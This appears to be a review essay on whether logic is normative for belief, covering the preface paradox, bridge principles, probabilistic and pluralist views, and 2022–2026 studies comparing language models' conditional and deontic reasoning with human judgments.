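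The last objection is the preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965. In Steinberger's version, an author writes a book about aardvarks, having checked every claim in it, and believes each one. But long books by careful authors nearly always contain mistakes, so she also believes that at least one of her claims is false, and perhaps apologises for it in the preface. Her beliefs cannot all be true, so they break the consistency principle. They also break the implication principle, because her claims plainly entail their conjunction, which she disbelieves. Yet it is hard to see which belief she should give up, because she has good evidence for every one.

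The preface paradox is the most troublesome of the four. The other three suggest that the implication principle is badly worded and that a few added conditions would repair it. But the aardvark book's author has enough time and memory and knows exactly what follows from what, and she still seems right to have inconsistent beliefs.

Harman's *Change in View* does allow a modest link between logic and belief, in a rule that if things a person believes immediately imply P, this "can be a reason" to believe P. The rule escapes the objections because it requires so little. The question is whether any stronger rule also escapes them.

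### MacFarlane's bridge principles

In 2004 the philosopher John MacFarlane proposed a systematic search. He used the term "bridge principle" for a general statement that links facts about entailment to what a reasoner ought to believe, and he sorted the candidates by three choices:

- The strength of the norm: whether the reasoner ought to do something, may do it, or merely has a reason to do it, which other reasons could outweigh.
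- Its polarity: whether it concerns believing the conclusion or not disbelieving it. Someone who has no opinion on a statement neither believes nor disbelieves it.
- Its scope: whether the "ought" applies only to the conclusion, to the premises and the conclusion separately, or to the whole combination of attitudes.

Three strengths, two polarities and three scopes make eighteen principles. The implication principle is one of them. Here it is beside two others, with MacFarlane's labels:

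| Label | If the premises entail C, then: | Belief revision | Clutter | Excessive demands | Preface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co+ | someone who believes the premises ought to believe C | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Wo− | one ought not to believe the premises while disbelieving C | Survives | Survives | Partly survives | Fails |
| Wr− | one has a reason not to believe the premises while disbelieving C | Survives | Survives | Largely survives | Survives |

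Wo− prohibits believing the premises while disbelieving the conclusion, so the engineer who sees the page load can comply by giving up a premise. It doesn't require anyone to form beliefs about Stalin and lizards, because having no opinion is allowed. It makes fewer excessive demands than Co+, but it still makes some. Nobody has to believe the theorem with the impossibly long proof, but a mathematician who accepts the axioms and disbelieves the theorem violates Wo− with no way of finding out. The aardvark author also violates it, and does so openly.

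Wr− permits the author's beliefs, because her reason to avoid the combination can be outweighed by her evidence that long books contain mistakes. MacFarlane thought that principles this weak miss how strictly we judge some combinations of attitudes. If someone believes that it is raining and that it is cold, but disbelieves that it is both, we normally think they have gone wrong, without asking whether they had good reasons on the other side. He called this the strictness test. Principles with a negative polarity have a further weakness, since a person who believes that it is raining and that it is cold, but has no opinion about whether it is both, would fully satisfy them.

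If a principle demands too much, an obvious fix is to restrict it to entailments that the reasoner knows about. MacFarlane objected that the less logic people knew, the freer they would then be to believe what they liked, even though people study logic partly to find out what they should already have believed. If the principle instead applies to any entailment the reasoner believes in, it also covers mistaken ones, so an engineer who thinks that affirming the consequent is valid would be under pressure to reason that way. This has some merit, since ignoring one's own rules is incoherent in a way that following bad rules is not. But the principle then tests whether the engineer follows her own views about logic rather than whether those views are correct.

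Evershed (2021), in *Another way logic might be normative*, counts 72 principles after also distinguishing actual from apparent entailments, and belief from degrees of belief. None meets all of MacFarlane's requirements, because the requirements conflict. To pass the strictness test, a principle must use an "ought" that nothing can outweigh, but to handle the preface paradox, it must use one that can be outweighed. Principles about apparent entailments fare better against the excessive-demands objection, while those about actual entailments fare better against MacFarlane's complaint about ignorance.

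MacFarlane responded to the preface paradox by accepting the conflict. The author ought to be consistent and also ought to believe that she has made mistakes somewhere, so she will fall short whatever she does. This view is possible, but the Stanford Encyclopedia is right to treat it as a last resort, since norms are not much use to an author who will break one of them however careful she is.

Principles that prohibit combinations of beliefs also don't specify how to get out of one. The engineer satisfies Wo− whether she decides that the server must be up or that the page she is looking at hasn't really loaded. The first response is better because she can see that the page has loaded. The philosopher Niko Kolodny concluded that there are no requirements of coherence as such. He argued that when someone believes both P and not-P, the only fault is that at least one of the beliefs lacks support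 from the evidence. He thought that caring about consistency beyond this would be a fetish for "psychic tidiness".

Kolodny's account explains the simple cases well, but it assumes that the evidence never equally permits belief in P and belief in not-P, which Broome disputes. Working out what the evidence supports also requires logic, because if A entails B, whatever counts in favour of A should also count in favour of B. The aardvark author fits Kolodny's view better than MacFarlane's, because each of her beliefs matches her evidence even though they can't all be true.

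Some philosophers have replaced consistency with a weaker requirement of coherence. Branden Fitelson and Kenny Easwaran proposed, roughly, that a set of beliefs is coherent if no other set would be at least as accurate in every possible case and more accurate in some. The author's beliefs can pass this test. Replacing her belief that the book contains a mistake with the belief that it is flawless would make her more accurate if the book were flawless, but less accurate if it weren't.

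### Uncertainty that adds up

It is tempting to say that the author doesn't fully believe her claims and is only very confident of them. Hartry Field, a philosopher of logic, built a bridge principle on this idea. If the premises A₁ to Aₙ entail C, a person's degrees of belief, written cr, ought to satisfy

cr(C) ≥ cr(A₁) + … + cr(Aₙ) − (n − 1)

A person's uncertainty about a conclusion should be no greater than the sum of their uncertainties about its premises. This norm applies to believers the rule that Evans and colleagues used to define probabilistic validity.

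If the author is 99% confident in each of ten claims, her uncertainties of 0.01 add up to 0.10, so she should be at least 90% confident that all ten are true. With a hundred such claims, the uncertainties add up to 1, and Field's principle no longer sets a minimum above zero for her confidence in the conjunction. She can therefore disbelieve it without fault.

The limit describes the worst case, in which no two mistakes ever occur together. Imagine a hundred equally likely situations and a hundred claims, with a different claim false in each situation. Every claim is 99% likely to be true, and there is no situation in which all of them are. At the other extreme, the claims might all be false in the same single situation, and then the whole book is 99% likely to be correct. If the claims are independent, the probability that they are all true is

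0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So the author should be 99% sure of each claim and about 63% sure that the book contains a mistake. The chance that all the claims so far are true first drops below one half when the count reaches 69. No single claim accounts for this, and rereading the argument from the individual claims to their conjunction won't reveal a bad step, because the argument is valid.

Field's principle also covers some of the errors that psychologists have studied. With a single premise, it requires at least as much confidence in the conclusion as in the premise. The students who thought Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller violated this. As with Wo−, they can adjust either degree of belief to satisfy the principle.

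The principle handles belief revision and the preface paradox well, but it still demands too much. A logical truth follows from no premises, so n = 0 and the formula requires a degree of belief of 1, or certainty, in every logical truth, however complicated. Nobody has achieved this, and a mathematician who is 80% confident of a difficult theorem of logic before anyone has proved it seems entirely reasonable.

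Another complaint is that the rules for belief now come from probability theory, and logic matters only as part of it. Some philosophers accept this and would drop talk of plain belief altogether. Harman, by contrast, thought that people don't generally have numerical degrees of belief, and that believing P more strongly than Q may only mean that it would be harder to stop believing P than Q. If he was right, Field's formula describes a standard that people's beliefs can roughly match or fail to match, but not a calculation that they carry out.

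### Guiding, evaluating and criticising

Steinberger (2019), in *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, argues that philosophers in this debate have been answering different questions. He distinguishes norms that guide someone who is deciding what to do (directives), norms that set a standard for evaluating the result (evaluations), and norms that give a basis for praising or blaming the person (appraisals).

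His example comes from ethics. Suppose the right act is whichever one produces the most happiness. A man lends his bicycle to a friend whose car has broken down, and the friend dies in an accident on the way to work. By that standard the loan was wrong, because its consequences were terrible. But nobody would blame the man, and the standard couldn't have helped him decide, because he couldn't foresee the accident. These would be strong objections to the standard as advice or as a basis for blame, but they aren't objections to it as a standard for evaluating acts.

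Steinberger assesses objections to bridge principles by asking whether the principle is meant for evaluation, advice or criticism. A principle meant as advice has to account for limits of memory and time, which a principle meant for evaluation can ignore. Whether a principle meant for criticism can ignore them depends on how much we can expect of the reasoner. A teacher can fault a beginner for missing a proof that uses last week's rules, but not for missing one that needs methods the class hasn't reached.

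| Should the norm take account of: | For guiding | For evaluating | For criticising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief revision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clutter | Yes | No | Depends on what one can expect |
| Excessive demands | Yes | No | Depends on what one can expect |
| The preface paradox | In some contexts | No | In some contexts |

The last row needs some explanation. An author can follow advice about what to believe faultlessly for every claim in her book and still have good reason to expect a mistake, because such advice can't guarantee truth. A standard for evaluating beliefs is stricter, because we want beliefs to be true. If the book contains a mistake, one of her claims falls short of that standard, and if it doesn't, her belief that it contains one falls short. We can judge that one of her beliefs falls short without advising her to change any of them.

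Harman wanted advice a person could follow. Field, at least in his later work, offered a standard for evaluation, and Steinberger finds MacFarlane wavering between evaluation and criticism. Harman and Field could therefore both be right, because logic could be a standard for evaluating reasoning even if people can't get useful directions from it. The same distinction matters when scoring the steps of a model's chain of thought, since a score can be a fair evaluation of the text without being a sensible guide to producing it.

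Steinberger also defends his own guiding principle. If, as far as a reasoner can tell, some premises entail a conclusion, the reasoner has a reason to keep the relevant beliefs in line with that entailment. With only a few premises, this reason is nearly always decisive, which explains why it seems odd to believe that it is raining and that it is cold, but not that it is both. With a book's worth of premises, other reasons can outweigh it.

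Evershed is not persuaded that this removes the conflict between strictness and the preface paradox. The principle does leave open how many premises are more than a handful, but Field's arithmetic suggests why there should be no sharp line. With three claims at 99% each, the probability of their conjunction can't fall below 97%, so disbelieving it makes no sense. With thirty claims it can fall to 70%, and with a hundred to zero. One would expect reasoners who can't do these calculations to use something like a rule of thumb that weakens gradually as premises are added.

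### Invalid arguments, and the case that logic isn't normative

Evershed proposes to derive norms from the invalidity of an argument, whereas nearly everyone in the debate had looked for norms that follow from validity. Such a norm has the form "if the premises do not entail C, then …", where the rest restricts how one may reason from the premises to C. Evershed maps out the possible versions, as MacFarlane did, and concludes that some of them meet Harman's challenge.

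The engineer's case shows why the idea is attractive. Her premises don't entail that the server is down, so she shouldn't treat them as settling that it is. This advice doesn't require her to believe pointless consequences of her premises, and it leaves her free to give up a premise. But the restriction is hard to word without prohibiting too much. "Never believe what your premises don't entail" would rule out almost everything people learn from experience, including her reasonable estimate that the server is probably down. A defensible version has to be limited to conclusions that someone presents as following necessarily, so it would constrain people only when they claim to be reasoning deductively.

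The philosopher Gillian Russell rejected the idea that logic is normative in her 2020 paper "Logic Isn't Normative". On her view, as Evershed reports it, logic would be normative only if facts about entailment produced norms without help from other normative assumptions. Russell accepts that there could be good bridge principles, but their existence wouldn't establish that entailment produces norms by itself.

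The argument from truth to consistency illustrates her point. Suppose that people ought to believe something if and only if it is true. Inconsistent beliefs can't all be true, so people ought not to have them. Logic supplies only the claim that inconsistent beliefs can't all be true, and the "ought" comes entirely from the opening assumption. Similarly, a bus timetable and a duty to be at work by nine may together imply that someone ought to catch the 8:10, but nobody would call the timetable normative. Frege had already noticed that the laws of physics yield prescriptions in the same way.

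Russell's claim seems right as far as it goes, and its consequences are less serious than the title of her paper suggests. Anyone who wants true beliefs still has reason to care about validity, just as someone who has to get to work has reason to read the timetable. But logic has no authority of its own that binds people regardless of their aims. In keeping with this conclusion, *Bridge Principles and Epistemic Norms* starts from norms for belief that there are independent reasons to accept, and uses a formal model to show which bridge principles follow from them.

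Another possible role for logic is in public reasoning. Someone who asserts several things invites others to rely on them, and so must either stand by what those claims entail or retract at least one of them. A few philosophers, among them Catarina Dutilh Novaes, think that the norms of logic apply primarily to dialogue and only by extension to private thought. Harman's challenge has less force here because it concerned how people change their minds, which Harman himself distinguished from reasoning with others. For example, an engineer may reach a correct diagnosis by a hunch without having to justify it to anyone, but once she writes "so the server is down" in an incident report, her colleagues can fairly ask whether that conclusion follows.

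### Which logic

Anyone who decides to judge reasoning by logic must still choose which logic to use, because logicians disagree about some arguments. They disagree, for instance, about a classic proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. If √2 raised to the power √2 is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives 2, which is rational, so this is an example instead. One of the two cases must hold, so an example exists.

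Classical logicians accept this proof, but intuitionists do not, because it relies on the law of the excluded middle and never determines which of the two cases holds. Intuitionists hold that to establish a mathematical statement, one must be able to construct a proof of it, so they also refuse to infer A from "it is not the case that not-A". A proof assistant can make this disagreement visible, though it doesn't remove it. Lean, for example, allows classical reasoning and can list the axioms on which a proof depends.

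Logical monists believe that one logic correctly describes what follows from what, while logical pluralists believe that several do. J. C. Beall and Greg Restall defended a form of pluralism in 2005. In their account, a conclusion follows if it is true in every case in which the premises are true, and "case" has more than one legitimate meaning. If cases are complete ways for things to be, the result is classical logic. If they are stages of an investigation, at which some questions are still open, the result is intuitionistic logic. Both parties to the dispute about √2 can then be right about their own kind of consequence.

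Pluralism complicates the idea that logic tells people what to believe. If both logics are correct, an intuitionist has no grounds for criticising a classical mathematician who drops a double negation, because the two are playing by different rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the good objection that people can't decline to care whether their beliefs are true, as they can decline to play chess. If two logics both lead only from truths to truths and one allows more conclusions, someone who wants true beliefs has reason to use that one. The intuitionist can reply by denying that classical logic always preserves truth, which brings back the old dispute, or by pointing to another goal, such as finding the two numbers, which a constructive proof would produce.

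Field's pluralism starts from goals like these. He thinks we choose a logic by asking which norms for belief would best serve our purposes, and because those purposes compete, he sees no reason to expect one logic to be best. People can still argue sensibly about the choice, as they do over paradoxes and vague words. The philosopher Gila Sher disagrees with both kinds of pluralist. She thinks logic rests on highly general laws of reality, and that its norms hold because those laws do.

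This dispute matters less for everyday arguments than for the foundations of mathematics. Any argument that is invalid in classical logic is also invalid in intuitionistic logic, so the engineer gains nothing by switching. She would have to move to a system such as default logic, and then she could no longer present her conclusion as certain. An evaluator who marks steps as valid or invalid should say whether the standard is classical, but in most cases the choice won't change the verdict on affirming the consequent.

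### What a better machine would escape

Harman's objections concern people, who have limited memory, stamina and time. A machine with more memory and speed could follow much longer proofs and recognize some entailments that a person couldn't, so we could fairly expect more of it. In Steinberger's terms, this changes what counts as useful advice to the reasoner and fair criticism of it, but the standard for evaluating the result stays the same.

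But the excessive-demands objection remains. A machine using a truth table to check whether a set of statements built from 100 basic ones is consistent may have to go through 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰. At a billion billion rows a second, this would take some 40,000 years, and each further basic statement would double the time. There are better methods than truth tables, but no method settles every case in the full logic of "all" and "some". A physical device that must write out its proofs also can't prove a theorem whose proof has more steps than the universe has protons.

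Clutter gets worse as the number of beliefs grows. A machine with a million beliefs could form about 500 billion statements of the form "A or B" from pairs of them, and then combine those. It would have room for more useless consequences than a person has, but still no reason to derive them, and doing so would take time from better questions. It would have to choose which inferences to make, as Doyle argued of reasoners in general, and resource-rational analysis offers one way to choose.

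The objection from belief revision applies even to reasoners without human limits. When a conclusion conflicts with good evidence, any reasoner, however fast, has to decide whether to accept the conclusion or reject a premise, and the validity of the argument leaves both options open. A faster machine would discover such conflicts sooner and would probably face more of them.

The preface paradox would disappear only for a reasoner that never made mistakes, or at least had no reason to suspect that it did. A more reliable reasoner still faces the paradox, but only after making more claims. If a machine makes a tenth as many mistakes as the aardvark author, so that it is right 99.9% of the time, the probability that a thousand independent claims are all true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, again about 37%. The machine should be confident of each claim and also expect a mistake somewhere among them, and if it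 writes more than people do, it will often be in this position.

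## 2022 to 2026: language models compared with logic and with people

Language models learn from human writing, including its fallacies, so researchers soon asked whether the models reproduced human errors. In 2022 Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues tested models on syllogisms, Wason's selection task and simple inferences between sentences. Like people, the models did better when the believable answer was also the logical one. Millière and Buckner note that the models were also less confident on the problems that people took longer to answer. In 2024 Tiwalayo Eisape and colleagues compared models with people on syllogisms. The models largely succeeded, but their answers, like people's, were affected by the order of the terms in the premises, which has no bearing on validity.

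Later studies have examined whether such errors become less common as models improve, and whether models' answers follow logic or match people's answers when the two differ. Their findings seem to conflict, mostly because the studies define a correct answer differently.

### Errors that a theory of human reasoning predicts

*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) bases its test on the erotetic theory of reasoning, which the philosopher Philipp Koralus developed with Salvador Mascarenhas. "Erotetic" means "concerned with questions". According to the theory, people treat a premise containing "or" as a question with several possible answers and use the next piece of information to choose among them. This is quick, but it can lead them to discard a possibility too early.

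Suppose we know that one of two things is true. Either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. We also know that Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace? In data from an earlier experiment, 60% of people said yes. The theory explains their answer in three steps:

1. The first premise raises two alternatives, one with an ace and a king and one with a queen and a jack.
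2. Sally's king matches the king in the first alternative and nothing in the second.
3. People drop the second alternative and conclude that Mary has an ace.

But Sally's king doesn't rule out the second alternative. If John has a queen, someone else has a jack, and Sally has a king, both premises are true whether or not Mary has an ace.

The theory also explains how people recover from such mistakes. Someone who asks "What if John has the queen?" brings back the missing alternative and sees the problem. Koralus proved that a reasoner who asks enough such questions will eventually meet normative standards of rationality. Conclusions that further questions would not overturn are close to what people would endorse on reflection.

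Richardson and colleagues used a program that calculates the theory's predictions. The program randomly altered standard forms such as modus ponens, for instance by adding a negation or another alternative. It kept a problem only if the theory predicted that people would draw a particular invalid conclusion from it. The researchers removed 17 faulty items, leaving 383 problems. They placed the problems in 12 imaginary settings so that models couldn't rely on familiar facts. In one, an alchemist lists properties of cosmic dust and vital mercury and asks what follows, if anything.

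Another language model translated each answer into formal notation, and software then checked whether the premises entailed it. If they didn't, the researchers checked whether the answer was a fallacy that the theory predicts.

The 38 models answered correctly 40.6% of the time on average, with a range from 18.6% to 91.7%. Accuracy had almost no correlation with general capability (r = 0.004), which the researchers measured by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between pairs of answers. However, the share of a model's errors that matched the predicted fallacies tended to rise with its rating. The rank correlation was 0.36 (1 would be perfect agreement), so there were many exceptions. For the 19 models with estimates of training compute, the correlation between this share and compute was 0.49.

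As models became more capable, a larger share of their mistakes were fallacies the theory predicts, but those fallacies did not rise significantly as a share of all answers. The study therefore doesn't show that better models commit more human fallacies. The researchers also didn't give the 383 problems to people. They called an error human-like if the theory predicted it, and the theory, which works well for Mary's ace, may be less accurate for randomly generated problems.

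Another experiment gives better evidence that models reason like people. People commit fewer fallacies on some problems when the premises come in a different order. Order doesn't change what follows from the premises, so it wouldn't affect a model that simply applied logical rules. But when Richardson and colleagues reversed the order of the premises, a statistically significant share of the fallacies became correct answers for 27 of the 38 models. The share was 68% for GPT-4.5 and 65% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

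### Valid conclusions that sound wrong

Most people would presumably withdraw the conclusion about Mary's ace once someone mentioned John's queen. Other departures from formal logic are harder to talk people out of. If a host says that you may have cake or fruit, you will infer that you may have cake, and reflection won't change your mind. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues tested models on ten patterns of inference, with 20 examples of each, in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026). Models had to say whether the conclusion followed by answering "yes", "no" or "undetermined".

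Formal logic and everyday judgment agree on four of the patterns, including modus ponens, and on those the reasoning models were right every time. They disagree on the other six. The last two columns give the percentage of answers that matched the everyday verdict, for four reasoning models and for three ordinary models that the researchers prompted to write a chain of thought:

| Example | Everyday verdict | Formal verdict | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
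|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 isn't 5, so if 2 + 2 is 5, there's a blue car outside | No | Yes | 1.3 | 40.0 |
| You must tell the truth, so you must tell the truth or lie | No | Yes | 12.5 | 50.0 |
| You may have cake or fruit, so you may have cake | Yes | No | 36.3 | 80.0 |
| It might be raining or snowing, so it might be raining | Yes | No | 58.8 | 96.7 |
| You may take the train, so you may also not take it | Yes | No | 16.3 | 38.3 |
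| It might be raining, so it might not be raining | Yes | No | 2.5 | 41.7 |

The blue car is an example of a vacuous conditional. In the truth table for "if A then B", the conditional is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. A reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3 model worked through this rule for a similar item about the Eiffel Tower being in London and Socrates being born in Greece, and answered "yes".

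*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same group, explains the puzzles about duty and permission. In standard deontic logic, you must do something if you do it in every permissible situation. If you tell the truth in all of them, then in all of them you tell the truth or lie, so it follows that you must tell the truth or lie, which is the second conclusion in the table. It sounds wrong because "or" seems to offer a choice. With permission, listeners draw a conclusion that the logic doesn't support. They take "You may have cake or fruit" to mean that they may have cake, but the sentence requires only one permissible situation in which they have one or the other, and in that situation they might have fruit.

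To measure which side a model takes, the 2026 study looks only at the six patterns on which the verdicts differ:

formalist bias = share of answers matching the formal verdict − share matching the everyday verdict

Scores range from −1 for a model that always follows everyday judgment to 1 for one that always follows formal logic. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 0.75 because it gave the formal answer 83.9% of the time and the everyday answer 8.9%. The fairest comparison is between models that share a base, such as the two versions of Qwen3, where the reasoning version scored 0.45 and the ordinary version −0.27.

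The researchers then told the models how to answer. One prompt asked for everyday interpretation and what people would naturally infer, and another asked for strict formal logic. A third told the model to decide whether the two diverge and to use whichever was more appropriate. The reasoning models' scores were:

| Model | No instruction | Everyday | Formal | Model decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
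| gpt-oss-20b | 0.62 | −0.04 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.75 | −0.01 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.36 | −0.50 | 0.86 | −0.48 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 0.45 | −0.52 | 0.99 | 0.22 |

The models followed instructions to use formal logic almost perfectly. When asked for everyday judgment, the two OpenAI models used it only about half the time. When the models had to choose, they differed on which style was appropriate.

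Ozeki and colleagues conclude that instructions give limited control over everyday reasoning. That may be right, but they have no human score to compare with the models' scores. They took their everyday verdicts from the literature in logic, philosophy and linguistics. A language model wrote most of the examples, and annotators with expertise in logic selected the best ones. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet checked the items against people's judgments at scale. A group of people who gave the everyday answer three-quarters of the time and the formal answer otherwise would score −0.5, about the same as OLMo and Qwen3 under the everyday prompt.

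The formal verdict on the blue car is also disputable, because it assumes that the English word "if" has its truth-table meaning. Many philosophers deny this. The inference is invalid in relevance logics, which require a connection between premises and conclusion. It also fails if "if A then B" expresses how likely B is given A, because the falsity of A doesn't determine that likelihood. The near-zero agreement of reasoning models with everyday judgment therefore shows that they follow the textbook treatment of "if". Whether they are reasoning correctly where people make an error depends on whether that treatment is correct.

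### Lawns and pizza

Morosi and colleagues did collect answers from people. Their final sample was 313 native speakers of Catalan, English, Italian or Spanish, and they gave the same questions to 25 models in October and November 2025. The questions used two kinds of conditional. One was like the promise of $50 for mowing the lawn, which people usually read as "if and only if". The other, which philosophers call a biscuit conditional, was like "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven", which means the pizza is there whether or not you are hungry.

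Each question described a situation, quoted a conditional and asked whether its "then" part was true. In the control questions, the situation alone determined the answer. In the critical questions, the "if" part was false. For example, Mary promised Paul €50 if he mowed the lawn, the lawn has not been mowed, and the question is whether Paul got the money.

| Question | Target answer | People | Models |
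|---|---|---|---|
| Control, "then" part true | Yes | Nearly all correct | No significant difference from people |
| Control, "then" part false | No | Less accurate | No significant difference from people |
| Critical, lawn type | No | More than 88% | Well below people |
| Critical, pizza type | Yes | 57% | Hardly ever |

After allowing for differences between questions and between respondents, the analysis implies that a model's odds of giving the target answer to a critical question were about 33 times lower than a person's. Language made almost no difference.

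Most of the models fell into two groups. Twelve, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the truth table. Eight others, including Llama 3.3 and Kimi K2, interpreted both kinds of conditional as "if and only if". Llama 3.3 gave the target answer to 97% of the critical lawn questions but 17% of the pizza ones, compared with 11% and 3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. People often change their interpretation to suit the sentence, but neither group of models did.

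The scoring treats the strengthened reading as correct. The logically correct answer to the question about Paul is that one can't tell, since Mary might have paid him for something else, but that answer gets no credit. A further problem is that 43% of people's own answers to the pizza questions missed the target.

Morosi and colleagues found no difference in average accuracy between reasoning models and ordinary ones. This seems to contradict the results on formalist bias, but their classification of the models suggests otherwise. Of the twelve models that kept to the truth table, ten are reasoning models or hybrids that can work in either mode, compared with three of the eight that read everything as "if and only if". The numbers are small and the models differ in many other ways, but the difference is in the same direction as the one between the two versions of Qwen3.

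### Rules about what people must do

People do much better on Wason's selection task when the rule concerns an obligation. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested nine models for the same effect with 80 rules of obligation and 80 descriptive rules about things like letters and numbers. One rule of obligation was that the nurse must wear gloves if blood is spilled, so the cards to check are spilled blood and no gloves.

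Every model did better on problems about obligations than on descriptive ones. With a plain prompt, gpt-oss-120b solved 100% of the obligation problems and 70% of the descriptive ones, and Qwen3 32B solved 99% and 60%. The smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, solved 17.5% and 12.5%. The strongest models were more accurate than people were in the pooled experiments (64% and 19%), but like people, they still did better on obligations. However, the two sets of figures come from different problems, and the researchers tested no people themselves.

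They also examined why models choose the wrong cards. People might look for cases that confirm the rule, or they might just pick the cards the rule mentions, which psychologists call matching bias. A rule containing a negation can separate the two explanations. Suppose the rule is that a card with an odd number on one side does not have an uppercase letter on the other. A lowercase card could confirm the rule, but the rule mentions uppercase letters. People tend to choose the uppercase card, which is correct here because it could break the rule.

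On rules of obligation, the models' errors mostly fit matching bias. For instance, gpt-oss-20b chose the unnecessary card that satisfied the "then" part 52.5% of the time when the rule mentioned it and 7.5% when it didn't. It chose the card that could break the rule 92.5% of the time when the rule mentioned it and 47.5% when it didn't, so some of its correct choices may have depended more on wording than on logic. The pattern was weaker on descriptive rules, where the reasoning models slightly preferred unnecessary cards that the rule did not mention.

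The group's 2025 study, however, found that neither reasoning about what is obligatory nor reasoning about what is certain or possible was consistently easier for models. The study also found that even the best models tested often accepted one of two logically equivalent inferences and rejected the other. The inferences were "If it's obligatory, it's permitted" and "If it's not permitted, it's not obligatory." That is a mistake whether we judge it by logic or by what people would accept on reflection.

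### Why the studies seem to disagree

Richardson and colleagues found that the errors of more capable models look more human, while the 2026 study of everyday reasoning found that reasoning models follow formal logic where people would not. Both can be true, because the studies differ in what they count as correct and in where they get the human answer:

| Study | What counts as correct | Source of the human answer |
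|---|---|---|
| Richardson and colleagues | Any conclusion that the premises entail | A theory's predictions |
| Ozeki and colleagues (2026) | The everyday verdict, with agreement with logic scored separately | Specialist literature and expert annotators |
| Morosi and colleagues | The strengthened or biscuit reading | Linguistic theory, compared with 313 people |
| Abe and colleagues | The two cards that could break the rule | Earlier experiments |

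A model makes no logical error if it answers that nobody can tell whether Paul got his €50, but Morosi and colleagues would mark that answer wrong. Training the model to guess that he didn't would raise its score on their test and lower it on a test of entailment.

"Human-like" also covers two kinds of inference in these studies. Inferring that Mary has an ace is a mistake that people would take back, while inferring that you may have cake is a sensible reading of what the host said, and people would stand by it. A good assistant should reject the first inference and accept the second, but none of the four studies tests a model on both. The same model could wrongly infer that Mary has an ace and also fail to infer from an offer of cake or fruit that you may have cake.

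A model can also commit fewer human fallacies than another even though they make up a larger share of its errors. If one model makes 50 errors, 15 of which are human fallacies, and another makes 10, 6 of which are, the share rises from 30% to 60%. Users therefore can't infer how often a model will make human-like errors from the share of its errors that are human-like. This doesn't explain Richardson and colleagues' result, because accuracy in their study didn't rise with capability.

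None of the four studies included the strongest models of late 2026, so the flat accuracy on the 383 problems is weak evidence of how well those models would do. Richardson and colleagues tested no model newer than early 2025 and limited reasoning models to 2,400 tokens of thinking. The two 2026 studies from Ozeki and Abe's group used only models with publicly available weights.

### Models that may not be attempting an answer

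In *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) object to much of this research. Developers train a base model only to continue text, not to follow instructions, and a likely continuation need not be correct. Textbooks contain wrong answers followed by explanations of why they are wrong, so a base model might answer a multiple-choice question with "C" and then explain the mistake. A researcher who looks only at the "C" will record a reasoning error.

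A language model could draw valid conclusions without using logic. Take the prompt "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore". A model can complete it by writing the name that hasn't yet been repeated and copying the words that followed it earlier. This gives "Sam made dinner", which is valid. But if the second sentence is "Sam made dinner", the same procedure gives "Ann had lunch", which is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

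Chan and colleagues gave 13 base models 7,600 prompts of each kind. Most models produced the predicted words for most prompts of both kinds. The other models were no better at logic and often made copying errors, such as writing that Ann "had dinner".

The main result has another possible explanation. Someone who reads "if" as "if and only if" would also give both answers, as many participants in experiments do. The garbled answers are better evidence of copying, because no reading of "if" would lead to them.

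The objection affects the older studies most. According to Chan and colleagues, Eisape's comparison used only base models, while Dasgupta and Lampinen's group tested both base models and models with further training. Nearly all the models in the later studies had further training. One exception, in Morosi and colleagues' sample, is a version of DistilBERT that learned to answer questions by copying a phrase from a passage. It got no critical questions right, but this is weak evidence of how it interprets conditionals.

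Chan and colleagues accept that the line between base models and models with later training is blurred, since developers now mix instructions and worked answers into the text that base models learn from. But they point out that nobody removes the bad reasoning from that text, whereas later training selects for good answers. They also accept that a researcher might get a base model to attempt correct answers, but say the researcher must show that it is doing so.

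I think they are right that a wrong continuation isn't enough to show a bias in reasoning. Psychologists face a similar problem with people. One participant in the Linda experiment, for example, thought the question asked for an opinion. Instruction training doesn't entirely remove the problem. A trained model given the question "Does B follow from A?" will probably try to answer it, but the question can still be read as being about formal logic or about ordinary conversation.

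### Whether models infer at all

Some philosophers and computer scientists think it is a mistake to describe any of this as reasoning. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, describes a language model as a fixed function, κ, that takes a limited stretch of text and gives a probability for each possible next token. On this description, following a rule such as modus ponens means that whenever x states the premises and y the conclusion,

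κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

for some small δ, and that this continues to hold when someone rewrites the premises without changing their logic. Training rewards likely text and guarantees neither condition. Højer would replace "reasoning" with "inference", but in the statistician's sense of predicting from data.

Researchers can measure whether a system meets Højer's second condition. Richardson and colleagues' models failed a version of it when reversing the order of the premises changed their answers. But premise order affects people too, so if failing the condition showed that a system doesn't reason, it would show that people don't reason either. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy" of concluding that, because developers trained a model to predict tokens, it does nothing else. The training objective doesn't describe everything the trained system does.

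*Language and Thought* (2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that language models succeed at general reasoning when judged by a deliberately low standard. A system meets this standard if it regularly draws reasonably good inferences across many of the domains that people reason about, without merely repeating what it has memorised. The standard leaves open what kind of process produces the inferences, which is the question that most divides philosophers.

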